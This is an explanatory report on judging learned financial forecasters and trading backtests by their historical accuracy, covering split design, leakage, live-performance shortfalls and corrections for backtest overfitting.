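# Using learned forecasters in financial decisions when their accuracy has been measured only on historical data

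## What does accuracy on a historical split measure?

A learned forecaster is a model whose forecasts come from patterns in past data. Some are regressions with a few inputs, and others are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can turn a month of company news into numbers. Fund managers use learned forecasters to predict returns, lenders to predict which borrowers will default, and companies to predict sales. Before they commit money, they can check forecasts only against outcomes that have already happened. So they usually hold back part of the historical data, fit the model on the rest, and compare its forecasts with the held-back outcomes.

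A historical split divides past data by date and holds back some dates for testing. Accuracy on the split measures how far off the forecasts would have been on the held-back dates. People who act on the model care about its accuracy in the live period, the time after it goes into use. A good score cannot confirm the assumptions needed to expect similar accuracy in that period.

### From past data to a profit figure

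A forecaster might predict next month's return on each of several hundred shares. *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations* (Guo and Hauptmann, 2025), a paper from the Geneva asset manager RAM Active Investments, describes such a system. Some of its inputs are "factors", numbers that describe a share's valuation, quality or growth. The others come from news about the company in a window before the forecast date, which a language model converts into a list of numbers. A smaller network combines the two sets of inputs and outputs a predicted return. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared gap between predicted and actual returns.

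To trade on a forecast, a fund needs a rule that turns it into a position. The simplest rule is to sort the shares by predicted return and buy the top tenth. Under a long-short rule, the fund also borrows shares in the bottom tenth, sells them, and buys them back later, which makes money if the price has dropped. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026) uses a long-short rule that buys the top fifth of companies each month and sells the bottom fifth, with equal amounts in each share. The rule's profit for the month is the average return of the first group minus that of the second.

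The same study also deducts trading costs of 20 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point) for each round trip of buying and selling, which it describes as conservative for large, heavily traded American shares. If the top group returns 1.4% in an average month and the bottom group 0.9%, the rule earns 0.5% a month before costs, and 0.3% if trading costs 20 basis points every month.

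Running such a rule month by month over old data gives a backtest, a simulation of what the rule would have earned. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes in-sample performance, measured on the data used to design the strategy, from out-of-sample performance, measured on data that played no part in the design. Only out-of-sample performance bears on how the strategy might do later.

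### Dividing the past by date

A full split has three parts. The training data determine the model's internal parameters. The validation data are used for choices that training does not make, such as how complex the model should be or how strong a forecast must be before the rule trades. The test data, which come last in time, are used to compute the score.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) splits its data in a typical way. Training covers at least 756 market dates, about three years. A gap of 140 dates follows, then 126 dates of validation, another gap of 140, and 126 dates of testing. The researchers set their alert thresholds on the validation block and did not use the test outcomes until the final evaluation. They repeated this for five successive half-years, from July 2009 to December 2011.

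Even when the rows of a data set are sorted by date, a model can be given numbers that nobody had yet, because a row may be dated before its numbers were published. A company's accounts for the quarter to March, for example, come out weeks after March ends. Le Grice (2026), in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, therefore delayed the inputs for about 300 large American companies: quarterly accounts by 63 trading days, monthly economic figures by 21, weekly jobless claims by 5, and news and search data by one. The data ran from 2015 to 2025, and the last year served as the test. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) has a stricter rule for economic series. It excludes a series from the main specification if the values as they stood at the time cannot be obtained.

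A single test block covers one stretch of market history, which may have happened to suit the model. Walk-forward testing spreads the test over many stretches. The researcher fits the model on data up to some date, tests it on the next block, then moves the date past that block and repeats the process to the end of the sample. The training window can expand to include all earlier data or roll forward at a fixed length. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) traces the method to Robert Pardo's 1992 work and describes it as still the industry standard for realistic trading simulation. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) uses it to refit a news-based strategy for every month from January 2005 through 2025, training only on earlier months and on returns that investors had already realised.

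A walk-forward score evaluates a procedure for fitting models, since each block tests a different fitted model. The model eventually used for trading is the next one in the series, which no block has tested.

The model that goes into use can also train on more data than the models that were tested. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that when training always precedes testing, the smallest training set and the data covered by the tests cannot add up to more than the whole sample. Someone with ten years of data who tests on the last five must fit the earliest model on five years or less, while the model that goes into use can train on all ten. If more data improves the model and the market keeps behaving as before, the walk-forward score is a little too pessimistic. The score is more pessimistic for complex models, which need more data to perform at their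 best, so the comparison favours simple ones.

### Why shuffled folds fail

Outside finance, researchers commonly use k-fold cross-validation to test on all their data. They split the sample into, say, five parts, or "folds", often after shuffling the rows. They train a model on four folds, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. This is sound when the rows are independent, as separate patients or photographs may be.

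Rows in a financial series are rarely independent. If the quantity to predict, the label, is the return over the next 20 trading days, Monday's and Tuesday's labels share 19 of their 20 daily returns. A random split will often put Tuesday in the training data and Monday in the test data, so a flexible model can score well on Monday by predicting Tuesday's label.

Li measured how much false skill this produces. The data were 3,000 simulated daily returns of pure noise, so no method could forecast them. The inputs were four moving averages of past returns, and the model simply looked up the most similar training day and repeated its 20-day return. Li then computed the correlation between forecasts and outcomes under several test methods, averaged over eight simulated samples:

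| Test method | Correlation (true value: zero) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five shuffled folds | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five unshuffled blocks | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five blocks, 20 days removed on each side of the test | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward with a 20-day gap | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% held back, with a 20-day gap | +0.044 | 0.028 |

A correlation of 0.3 between forecast and actual returns would be exceptionally high in a real market, and here it comes entirely from the shuffle. The unshuffled blocks use just as much data from the future, but almost none of it is close to a test day. In another run, Li removed all training days within a given distance of each test day. The correlation was 0.340 when only the test day itself was removed, and it fell to 0.134 at a distance of two days, 0.012 at ten days and zero at fourteen.

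Researchers separate training data from test data in two ways. Purging deletes every training observation whose label overlaps in time with a test label. An embargo deletes a further stretch after the test block, because the effects of an event inside the block can linger for days, though some papers call any such gap an embargo. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* uses a gap of 140 dates for a forecast horizon of at most 20 days, because its inputs include averages over the previous 60 days and the gap has to exceed the whole span of data that one training example uses. Li's rule of thumb is to make the gap as long as the label plus two or three times the period over which the data remain correlated. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration* fixes the length before the evaluation and does not tune it, so no one can adjust it until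 the result looks good.

As *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) points out, purged folds still place some of the tests earlier than the training data, which is not how anyone trades. The paper dropped five days on each side of the test block and, for some analyses, switched to a plain split into an earlier and a later period. Li explains why the order matters even when no labels overlap. A model trained on 2009 and tested on 2008 has learned from the aftermath of the crisis. Its score measures whether this kind of model could have fitted that era, but the investor's question is "could you have made that money at the time". Purging removes overlap but doesn't fix this. Li therefore recommends purged folds for choosing between models when the market seems stable, and walk-forward testing for any figure presented as a prediction of live performance.

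### Squared error, R² and the Sharpe ratio

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. On its own the number is hard to read, since it depends on how much returns vary. Out-of-sample R² fixes this by comparing it with the error of a simple benchmark over the same test dates:

R² = 1 − (sum of (actual return − forecast)²) ÷ (sum of (actual return − benchmark)²)

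R² is positive if the model beat the benchmark and negative if the benchmark did better. Its values are small in practice. If a share's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the benchmark is their long-run average, the benchmark's mean squared error is 25. A model with a mean squared error of 24.75 has an R² of 1%, and its typical miss is 4.97 points instead of 5.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the model. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) measures forecasts against the historical mean, the average return up to the forecast date. Of the individual predictors it tests, only the dividend-price ratio, which divides a share's dividends by its price, showed robust forecasting power. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) lists two other benchmarks, a forecast of zero and one that uses the latest price, and notes that zero and the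 historical mean give similar results when the mean is close to zero. The results differ when the mean is further from zero. Suppose the share above returns 1% in an average month. A forecaster that predicts 1% every month has an R² of zero against the historical mean but 3.8% against a benchmark of zero, even though it has no information about which months will be better.

R² describes forecasts. For the trading rule, the usual statistic is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Bailey and colleagues give the annual form:

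Sharpe ratio = (mean ÷ standard deviation) × √(number of periods in a year)

If the monthly returns of the long-short rule that earned 0.5% a month have a standard deviation of 2%, its annualized Sharpe ratio is 0.25 × √12, or 0.87. After costs, the mean return falls to 0.3% a month and the ratio to 0.52.

A Sharpe ratio measured on a historical split is a rough estimate from a limited sample. For independent, normally distributed returns, its standard error is approximately the square root of (1 + S²/2q)/y, where S is the annual Sharpe ratio, q the number of returns a year and y the number of years. In the example, five years of monthly data give a standard error of 0.45, so the Sharpe ratio after costs is little more than one standard error above zero. Le Grice's best combination of models had a Sharpe ratio of 2.44 on the held-back year 2025. By the same formula, the standard error for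 a single year is about 1, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 4.4. That interval does not account for the number of settings tried.

### The four conditions

More test data would narrow that range, but only for a market that resembles the tested one. To make this limit precise, Li imagines two markets that behave identically on every date used for training or testing and differently on the rest. Both produce the same test record, so no calculation on that record can tell them apart. Test accuracy carries over to actual use under four conditions.

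1. The live period comes from the same process as the test data. This fails when the relation between the inputs and returns changes, as when settings that suited the end of a bull market meet a bear market.
2. The researcher used the test data once. This fails through repetition, and López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, estimates that about 20 attempts on the same data typically produce a false discovery at the usual 5% significance level, even when each attempt is a proper walk-forward test.
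3. Nothing from after the forecast date entered the forecast. This fails when labels overlap, when a database holds corrected figures in place of the original ones, or when a language model's training text runs past the simulated date.
4. Acting on the forecast changes nothing. This fails when a fund's own orders push the price against it, or when other investors find the same pattern and trade on it until the profit is gone.

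## How much of a backtest survives in live use?

When one of these conditions fails, live returns can fall short of the backtest. Researchers have measured this shortfall by comparing strategies' returns before and after the date their rules were fixed. Strategies that banks sold to investors kept about a quarter of their backtested Sharpe ratio in live use, and return patterns from academic journals kept about half of their original return. Most of the strategies in these studies are fixed rules, not learned forecasters, but their designers knew past returns when they chose the rules, which is also a way of fitting a model to the past.

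### Trading algorithms and bank strategies

Quantopian was an online platform, since closed, where users wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a study by four Quantopian employees, compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later results. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which is a correlation below 0.16. Picking the algorithms with the highest backtested Sharpe ratios would therefore have been little better than picking at random.

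The short test partly explains this. By the formula in the previous section, a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect ranking of the algorithms by skill would have matched the later results poorly. The later Sharpe ratio also fell further below the backtested one when the user had run more backtests, which noise does not explain.

Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and the use of hedging predicted later performance better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation among algorithms it had not seen, and a portfolio of its picks earned a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. The researchers warn, in a passage reproduced in Quantpedia's *Quantopian's Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*, that most of the algorithms had their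 later test in the same period, so the model may only have learned which types of strategy did well in those months.

Guecioueur (2023) studied investors who built machine-learning strategies on a trading platform that supplied both the data and the algorithms. Some benefited substantially, but Sharpe ratios on data not used to design the strategies varied widely, even among investors who gave their models identical information.

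Strategies sold by investment banks allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because their rules are published and the banks typically cannot change them after launch. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 of these strategies, the unique ones with enough data from a database of about 3,000, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). On average, the strategies had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. Their median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, according to *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), a summary by the American investment firm Alpha Architect. The median fall for individual strategies was 73%.

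Alpha Architect's 2018 summary of the published version reports that only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their backtest, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio in the live period. Bad luck cannot plausibly explain so many negative results, because a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.20 would have about one chance in 200 of getting one over 4.6 years. The strategies are related and ran through the same years, so a bad period could hit many at once, but the fall in Sharpe ratio was at least 50% in every asset class.

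The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio in live use than the simplest, as one would expect if the extra rules mostly fitted accidents of the past. The fall came from lower returns, not higher risk. Some strategies also lost their intended exposures. Equity value strategies, which buy shares that look cheap, moved with other cheap shares in the backtest but not in live use. Currency and volatility strategies kept their intended exposures.

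Suhonen and Lennkh later examined the actual performance of 349 strategies from 17 banks from 2008 to 2017. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* reports that they found an excess return of 0.80% a year before costs and a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. Together these imply a volatility of only 0.9% a year, which suggests that the figures are for a portfolio of all the strategies, in which individual gains and losses largely cancel out. A broad mix of mediocre strategies can therefore have a respectable Sharpe ratio, though its return is still small. The equity strategies alone had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.21.

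### A larger sample of marketed strategies

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) covers eight times as many strategies, 1,726 in all. Ten unnamed financial institutions sold them to pension funds and other large investors between 2009 and 2025. The strategies trade shares, commodities, interest rates, currencies and credit. On average, each has 13.7 years of backtest and 5.6 years of live results.

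Strategies run at very different levels of risk, so Liu rescales every return to a volatility of 10% a year:

adjusted return = annual excess return × (10% ÷ annual volatility)

The adjusted return is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by 10%, so a strategy that earns 6% with a volatility of 15% has an adjusted return of 4%.

Liu compares strategies' returns over equal periods before and after launch. The average adjusted return fell from 3.6% a year in the six months before launch to 1.5% in the first six months live. With twelve-month periods, it fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10. The fall was largest for currency and commodity strategies and was not significant for interest-rate strategies.

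Liu's windows cover only a small part of each record, and the year before launch may be a low standard for comparison. The 1.20 that Suhonen and his co-authors found was for whole backtests, so an investor who relied on the full marketed record may have been more disappointed than Liu's figures suggest.

Liu compares each strategy with its peers to find out how much of a backtest reflects the strategy itself. The strategies fall into seven groups by how they make money, such as momentum, which buys recent winners, or carry, which collects a steady yield. Each strategy's daily benchmark is the average return of all the other strategies in its group, so no strategy is compared partly with itself. If a strategy earned 8% in a year when its peers also averaged 8%, the result is no evidence that its particular design helped.

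In their first year live, 59% of strategies did worse than their peers, and the median strategy trailed by 0.8 points. Liu finds that better backtests weakly predict higher raw returns in live use. An extra 10 points of return in the year before launch go with 1.4 extra points in the year after. This falls to 0.34 points when live returns are measured relative to peers, and to 0.25 when they are measured against a market index for the asset class. Liu concludes that marketed backtests mostly capture conditions that helped the whole group before launch.

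The regressions support this less firmly than the drop from 1.4 to 0.34 suggests. By Liu's definitions, only the raw live return is rescaled to 10% volatility, so some of the drop may come from a change of units. When Liu added the index's return as a control to the raw regression, the six-month slope barely moved, from 0.210 to 0.214. It should have fallen if shared market conditions explained why better backtests went with better live results.

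Liu also sorts launches into fifths by how far each group's average return in the twelve months before launch was above or below its long-run average. Strategies launched after the weakest conditions improved by about 0.8 points in their first live year, while those launched after the strongest lost about 4.5 points. This fits a pattern in which banks launch products when similar ones have done well and the good conditions then end.

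The evidence for the timing effect comes only from the comparison of fifths, however, and the error bars there are wide. In the regression for the raw fall, the strength of the market before launch has no significant effect. In the regression for the fall relative to peers, it has a significant positive coefficient. By Liu's definition, this means that strategies launched after strong markets fell less against their peers, but Liu interprets it as the opposite.

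Liu turns the result into a rule for investors, in which the expected live return is 0.137 times the backtested return, minus 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the group's recent return exceeds its average. A strategy with a 12% backtest that launches 1.5 standard deviations above average would be expected to lose almost 6% a year. The 5-point penalty looks too large. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of four to five points between them implies a penalty of 1.4 to 1.8 points per standard deviation. With that penalty, the same strategy would be expected to lose between 0.5% and 1% a year.

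Risk changed less than return, as it had in the earlier bank sample. Volatility was higher after launch for 49% of strategies, no different from chance, and maximum drawdown was worse for 54%. Liu also trained a model on earlier launches to predict which later ones would fail. Among strategies designed for steady returns, it was good at identifying those that would fall furthest from their backtests. This is partly automatic, because a strategy with a high backtest has further to fall. The model was no better than chance at identifying which of these strategies would lose money.

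The sample probably understates the shortfall. It omits strategies that banks backtested but never launched, and its returns are before transaction costs. An average live return of 1% leaves little to cover those costs. Liu works for Resonanz Capital, the asset manager that supplied the data, and states that the firm had no part in the design, analysis or drafting. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

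### Patterns published in academic journals

It is easier to trace how finance journals choose which patterns to publish than how banks choose which strategies to sell, because each paper states the years it studied and has a publication date. McLean and Pontiff (2017) used both dates in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They took 97 characteristics that 80 studies had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price rise. For each one, they tested a rule that bought the fifth of shares that should do best according to the original study and shorted the fifth that should do worst.

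During the years covered by the original studies, the average pattern earned 0.582% a month. It earned 0.402% between the end of those years and publication, a gap of 56 months on average, and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compares each pattern with its own earlier record, returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower after it. The researchers could reject two hypotheses: that returns had vanished after publication, and that publication had made no difference.

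Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, offer the strongest defence of such patterns. They rebuilt 153 of them with data from 93 countries and measured each one's alpha. Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to the market or known styles doesn't explain, though this study adjusts only for the market. They counted a pattern as replicated if its alpha was reliably above zero, and 82.4% passed. An earlier study by other researchers had found 35%. Most of the difference comes from testing alpha instead of raw return, and from leaving out patterns that the original papers had not found significant.

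Because all the patterns share one model, strong evidence for one value measure makes similar measures more believable, as does evidence from other countries. A conventional correction for testing many patterns at once gives 75.6%, so the result does not depend on this method alone. The 82.4% includes the years the original studies covered, so it shows that most of the findings are real patterns in the data but does not measure how much an investor would have earned later.

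Jensen and colleagues' results for later returns are close to McLean and Pontiff's. The average alpha of the American patterns fell 47%, from 0.49% a month in the original study periods to 0.26% afterwards. Of the patterns that were significant in the original paper, 83.3% still had a positive return. Two of the three researchers work at AQR Capital Management, a fund manager that may use similar strategies, but their data and code are public.

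### Three explanations for the shortfall

A strategy that disappoints may have rested on a pattern that never existed, which its designer found by luck among many attempts. The pattern may have been real until other investors traded on it and competed the profit away. Or it may still be real, and the backtest happened to end in an unusually good stretch. The consequences for an investor differ. A pattern that never existed won't come back, while a good stretch can return. Each explanation predicts a different record:

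| Explanation | Soon after the design period | Once other investors know of it | Against similar strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect never existed | Returns drop at once | No further drop | Falls behind |
| Investors competed it away | Returns hold up | Returns drop, most where trading is cheap | Falls with them |
| The backtest fell in a favourable period | Returns drop when conditions change, and may recover | No particular change | Keeps pace |

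The period between the end of a study's data and its publication helps to separate luck from competition. Few outsiders know of the pattern then, so a drop must come mostly from luck in the original result. Some traders may have read an early draft, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop in this period as the most that luck can explain. They estimate that traders who learned from the paper caused the further drop of 32 points after publication.

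In the first twelve months after the original data end, returns were about the same as before, and they were lower only after that. This suggests that luck explains even less of the drop, since a lucky result should fade as soon as the data end. McLean and Pontiff advise caution, because dividing the data so finely leaves few observations in each part.

Other evidence in the study also points to competition. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and so did short selling of the shares that the pattern identified as overpriced. Returns stayed higher for patterns concentrated in shares that are risky to hold or expensive to trade, where competitors would find it hardest to profit. A general decline over time doesn't explain the drop, because returns after publication were still 53% lower when the researchers compared each pattern with the others in the same month.

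Jensen and colleagues test patterns on data from before the original study's period, when nobody could have read about the pattern and competed away its returns. If the original results were honest and markets had not changed, each extra 1% of alpha in the original years should go with about 0.9% in any other period. They found 0.57% in the earlier years and 0.26% in the later ones. The shortfall in the earlier years suggests some selection of lucky results, though markets may also have worked differently then. The larger shortfall in the later years is consistent with competition reducing returns further. Jensen and colleagues say only that either selection or competition may have affected the highest alphas.

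The evidence for luck is much stronger for products sold on a backtest. In *The Smart Beta Mirage*, Huang, Song and Xiang (2023) studied American "smart beta" funds, which track an index that weights shares by a formula instead of by company size. The indexes had an average alpha of 2.77% a year over about 13 years before their funds were listed, and −0.44% a year over about six years afterwards.

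Huang and colleagues then tested each explanation. To remove the effect of favourable periods, they compared each index with the first one built on the same theme, such as value shares. The decline was about as large as before. To remove the effect of publication, they looked only at years after the academic paper on the theme had appeared, and still found a decline. The decline was no larger for bigger funds, whose trades would move prices against them the most.

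The decline varied with how much freedom the designer had. It was largest for indexes that combine several themes, and larger when the fund company helped design the index. It was smaller for indexes restricted to the members of an existing one, and smaller again for indexes tracked by several funds, which no single company could tailor. Fund companies had a reason to use this freedom because investors put more money into funds with better backtests.

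Huang and colleagues reject the favourable-period explanation that Liu prefers. The two studies probably differ partly because they compare different periods. Liu compares the last year before launch with the first year after, and a single year depends heavily on market conditions. Huang and colleagues use the full records, so good and bad periods average out over 13 years, while the effects of the designer's choices remain. Liu also compared launch months with random months from the preceding three years and found no sign that institutions launch each strategy at its best moment. That rules out selective launch timing, but not the selection of rules that happened to suit the whole backtest. The larger falls among complex bank strategies also fit Huang and colleagues' explanation.

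Some of the best-known evidence does not distinguish luck from competition as the reason performance falls. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study of published share-return patterns, finds that publication year alone explains 30% of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fall, and that each later year of publication adds five percentage points to the fall. Later patterns could be doing worse because researchers had tried more ideas by then, or because more money was ready to trade on their findings. Both luck and competition would also explain why, in McLean and Pontiff's data, the patterns with the highest original returns fall furthest.

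A common rule of thumb is to halve the Sharpe ratio of any backtest. Harvey (2015), in *Backtesting*, calls this a serious mistake because the right discount for luck depends on the result. A very high Sharpe ratio needs only a moderate cut, but a marginal one may need to be cut almost to zero, because a search through many strategies could easily produce it by chance.

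## Why does the best of many backtests mislead?

A Sharpe ratio that would be impressive from a single backtest can be ordinary for the best of a hundred. To judge it, an investor needs to know the number of trials, meaning every model or setting that anyone tried on the data, reported or not. Statisticians have worked out how good the best result should look by luck alone, and two standard corrections build on that work. Both require a complete count of trials, and language models that write and test strategies in bulk are increasing the number.

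### How good luck can look

For a worthless strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the earlier formula for the standard error reduces to 1/√T over T years, or 0.45 for five years. Such a strategy has about a 1 in 80 chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1.0 over five years, so a researcher who tests one will seldom be misled. If the researcher tests 45 unrelated strategies of this kind, there is a 44% chance that at least one will exceed 1.0, and investors will hear about that one.

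*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) compares choosing the best of many backtests to a mailing scheme. A financial adviser tells half of 10,240 people that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. Each month, the adviser writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, splitting them in half the same way. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and don't know about the other letters.

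For N independent worthless strategies, Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the average Sharpe ratio of the best one:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√T) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The bracketed term is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, and multiplying by 1/√T converts it into a Sharpe ratio. For 45 trials, the two Z⁻¹ values are 2.01 and 2.40, and the bracketed term is 2.24. Dividing by √5 (also about 2.24) gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.0 on five years of data.

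Solving the formula for T gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years needed to keep the expected best of N worthless strategies down to a chosen Sharpe ratio:

minimum years ≈ (bracket ÷ chosen Sharpe ratio)²

| Independent trials | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Years needed to keep it at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
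| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

With five years of data, the chance that at least one of 45 worthless strategies will reach an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.0 in a backtest is only 44%, and it takes about 235 trials to raise that chance to 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that more than 45 trials make this result "almost guaranteed".

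The formula assumes independent trials, but in practice people mostly test variations on one idea. Bailey and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of random prices and tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the direction of the bet and the loss that triggers an exit. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that this version's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

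With 8,800 independent trials, the formula predicts a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. The simulation's best was 1.27, which is what about 100 independent trials would produce. That makes sense because a rule that buys on the 11th of the month holds nearly the same position as one that buys on the 12th. This was a single simulation, so 100 is a rough estimate. In 400 runs of a similar program, the best rule's Sharpe ratio centred on 0.9 in the data used for the search and on zero in new random data.

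Bailey and colleagues show that a worthless strategy can lose money on average in new data, rather than just breaking even. If prices tend to drift back to an earlier level, the rule that gained most from a rise will be betting on a further rise just as prices start to fall. Bailey and colleagues conclude that, without controls for overfitting, a good backtest is a sign of negative future results. The live records of marketed strategies don't support so broad a claim, because strategies with better backtests had slightly better live returns.

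### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) tests whether a chosen strategy beats the highest Sharpe ratio expected from the trials if none of them had skill. The calculation requires the chosen strategy's returns and the Sharpe ratio of every trial, all stated per period (per day, for daily returns).

1. Count the trials, N, and compute the variance of their Sharpe ratios, V.
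2. Compute the hurdle, which is √V times the bracket in the formula above. The measured spread of the trials replaces 1/√T.
3. Compute how many standard errors the chosen strategy lies above the hurdle, where SR is its Sharpe ratio and n the number of returns: z = (SR − hurdle) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²).
4. Convert z into a probability with the normal distribution. The usual pass mark is 0.95.

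Returns have negative skewness when large losses are more common than large gains, and high kurtosis when extreme returns are frequent. Both make a Sharpe ratio less reliable.

The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days. The strategy is the best of 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5, which puts the hurdle at an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.79. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, giving a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90, so it fails. With normally distributed returns, it would still fail narrowly, at 0.94.

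The 0.90 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly 1.79 would show less than 2.5 in 90% of samples this long. The post misreads it as a 90% chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is positive. The chance that the strategy is good also depends on how many of the candidates were good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion as one of five common errors.

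The correction depends on an accurate count of trials. If the researcher in the example reported ten trials instead of 100 and the variance stayed the same, the deflated Sharpe ratio would rise from 0.90 to 0.99.

Correlated trials are harder to deal with because it is unclear what to count. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 100 strategies for large American shares and recorded all 102 backtests. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 for 2017 to 2021, above the hurdle of 1.21, but its deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86 was too low to pass.

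The strategies used only 22 different combinations of inputs, however. With N at 22 and the same variance, the hurdle would be about 0.93 and the deflated Sharpe ratio about 0.96, which would pass. In the held-back years, 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, while holding all the shares in equal amounts had a ratio of 0.60. The full count gave the better warning here, although with only four years of data, the range around 0.18 is wide (−0.80 to 1.14). Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials by principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the differences among the trials.

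Short samples make the test very hard to pass, even for a good strategy. Suppose one of 100 independent trials has a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 and the rest are worthless. With five years of data, a strategy needs a measured Sharpe ratio of almost 1.9 to pass, and the good one would reach that only about 3% of the time. With twenty years of data, it would pass about 60% of the time.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

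The deflated Sharpe ratio is used to evaluate one strategy's result, while *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for evaluating the selection process. The method estimates how often the strategy that performs best on one half of the data does worse than the median strategy on the other half. This procedure, called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, needs the full return series of every trial.

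1. Put the returns in a table with one row per date and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks in date order. Sixteen is a common choice.
3. Take half of the blocks for selection and keep the other half for testing. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this, and the procedure uses them all.
4. For each way, find the trial with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half and rank it against the other trials in the test half.
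5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which that trial ranks below the median.

The researchers applied this method to the 8,800 monthly rules tested on random prices and got a 55% probability of overfitting. They then added a real monthly pattern by raising the average return on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much above the 1.27 from random prices, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

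A probability of 50% is not reassuring, because unrelated worthless strategies produce that result on average. The winner in one half of the data has a random rank in the other. The paper also reports figures close to 100% for worthless strategies, but these come from simulations that force each strategy's Sharpe ratio to be zero over the whole sample, so a strategy that does well in one half must do badly in the other. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a model when the probability exceeds 5%.

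Leaving failed trials out of the table biases the estimated probability of overfitting, and so does adding trials that nobody expected to work, since a mediocre strategy then ranks high. Something similar happened in Gencay's search, where the estimated probability was only 1% but the best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18. The winner kept its rank because most of the other candidates lost money. The estimate can also mislead in the other direction. If every trial is about equally good, the winner's rank is random and the probability is high, even though any of them would have been a sound choice.

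Picking the best backtest often fails to identify a good strategy when there is too little data. In simulations with 99 worthless strategies and one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, the probability of overfitting was 70% to 80% on 1,000 days of data and 40% to 50% on 2,000 days. When the good strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2, the probability was 10% to 20% on 1,000 days.

Neither correction detects a backtest that uses future information. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 35, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible value.

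### When a test set is no longer held back

A researcher who keeps changing a model's settings and retesting it on held-back data until the result looks good is slowly fitting the model to that data. About one in 1,000 worthless strategies will show a Sharpe ratio above 1.0 on both five years of design data and two held-back years. Someone who screens 1,000 of them can expect to find one, and can truthfully report that it passed an out-of-sample test.

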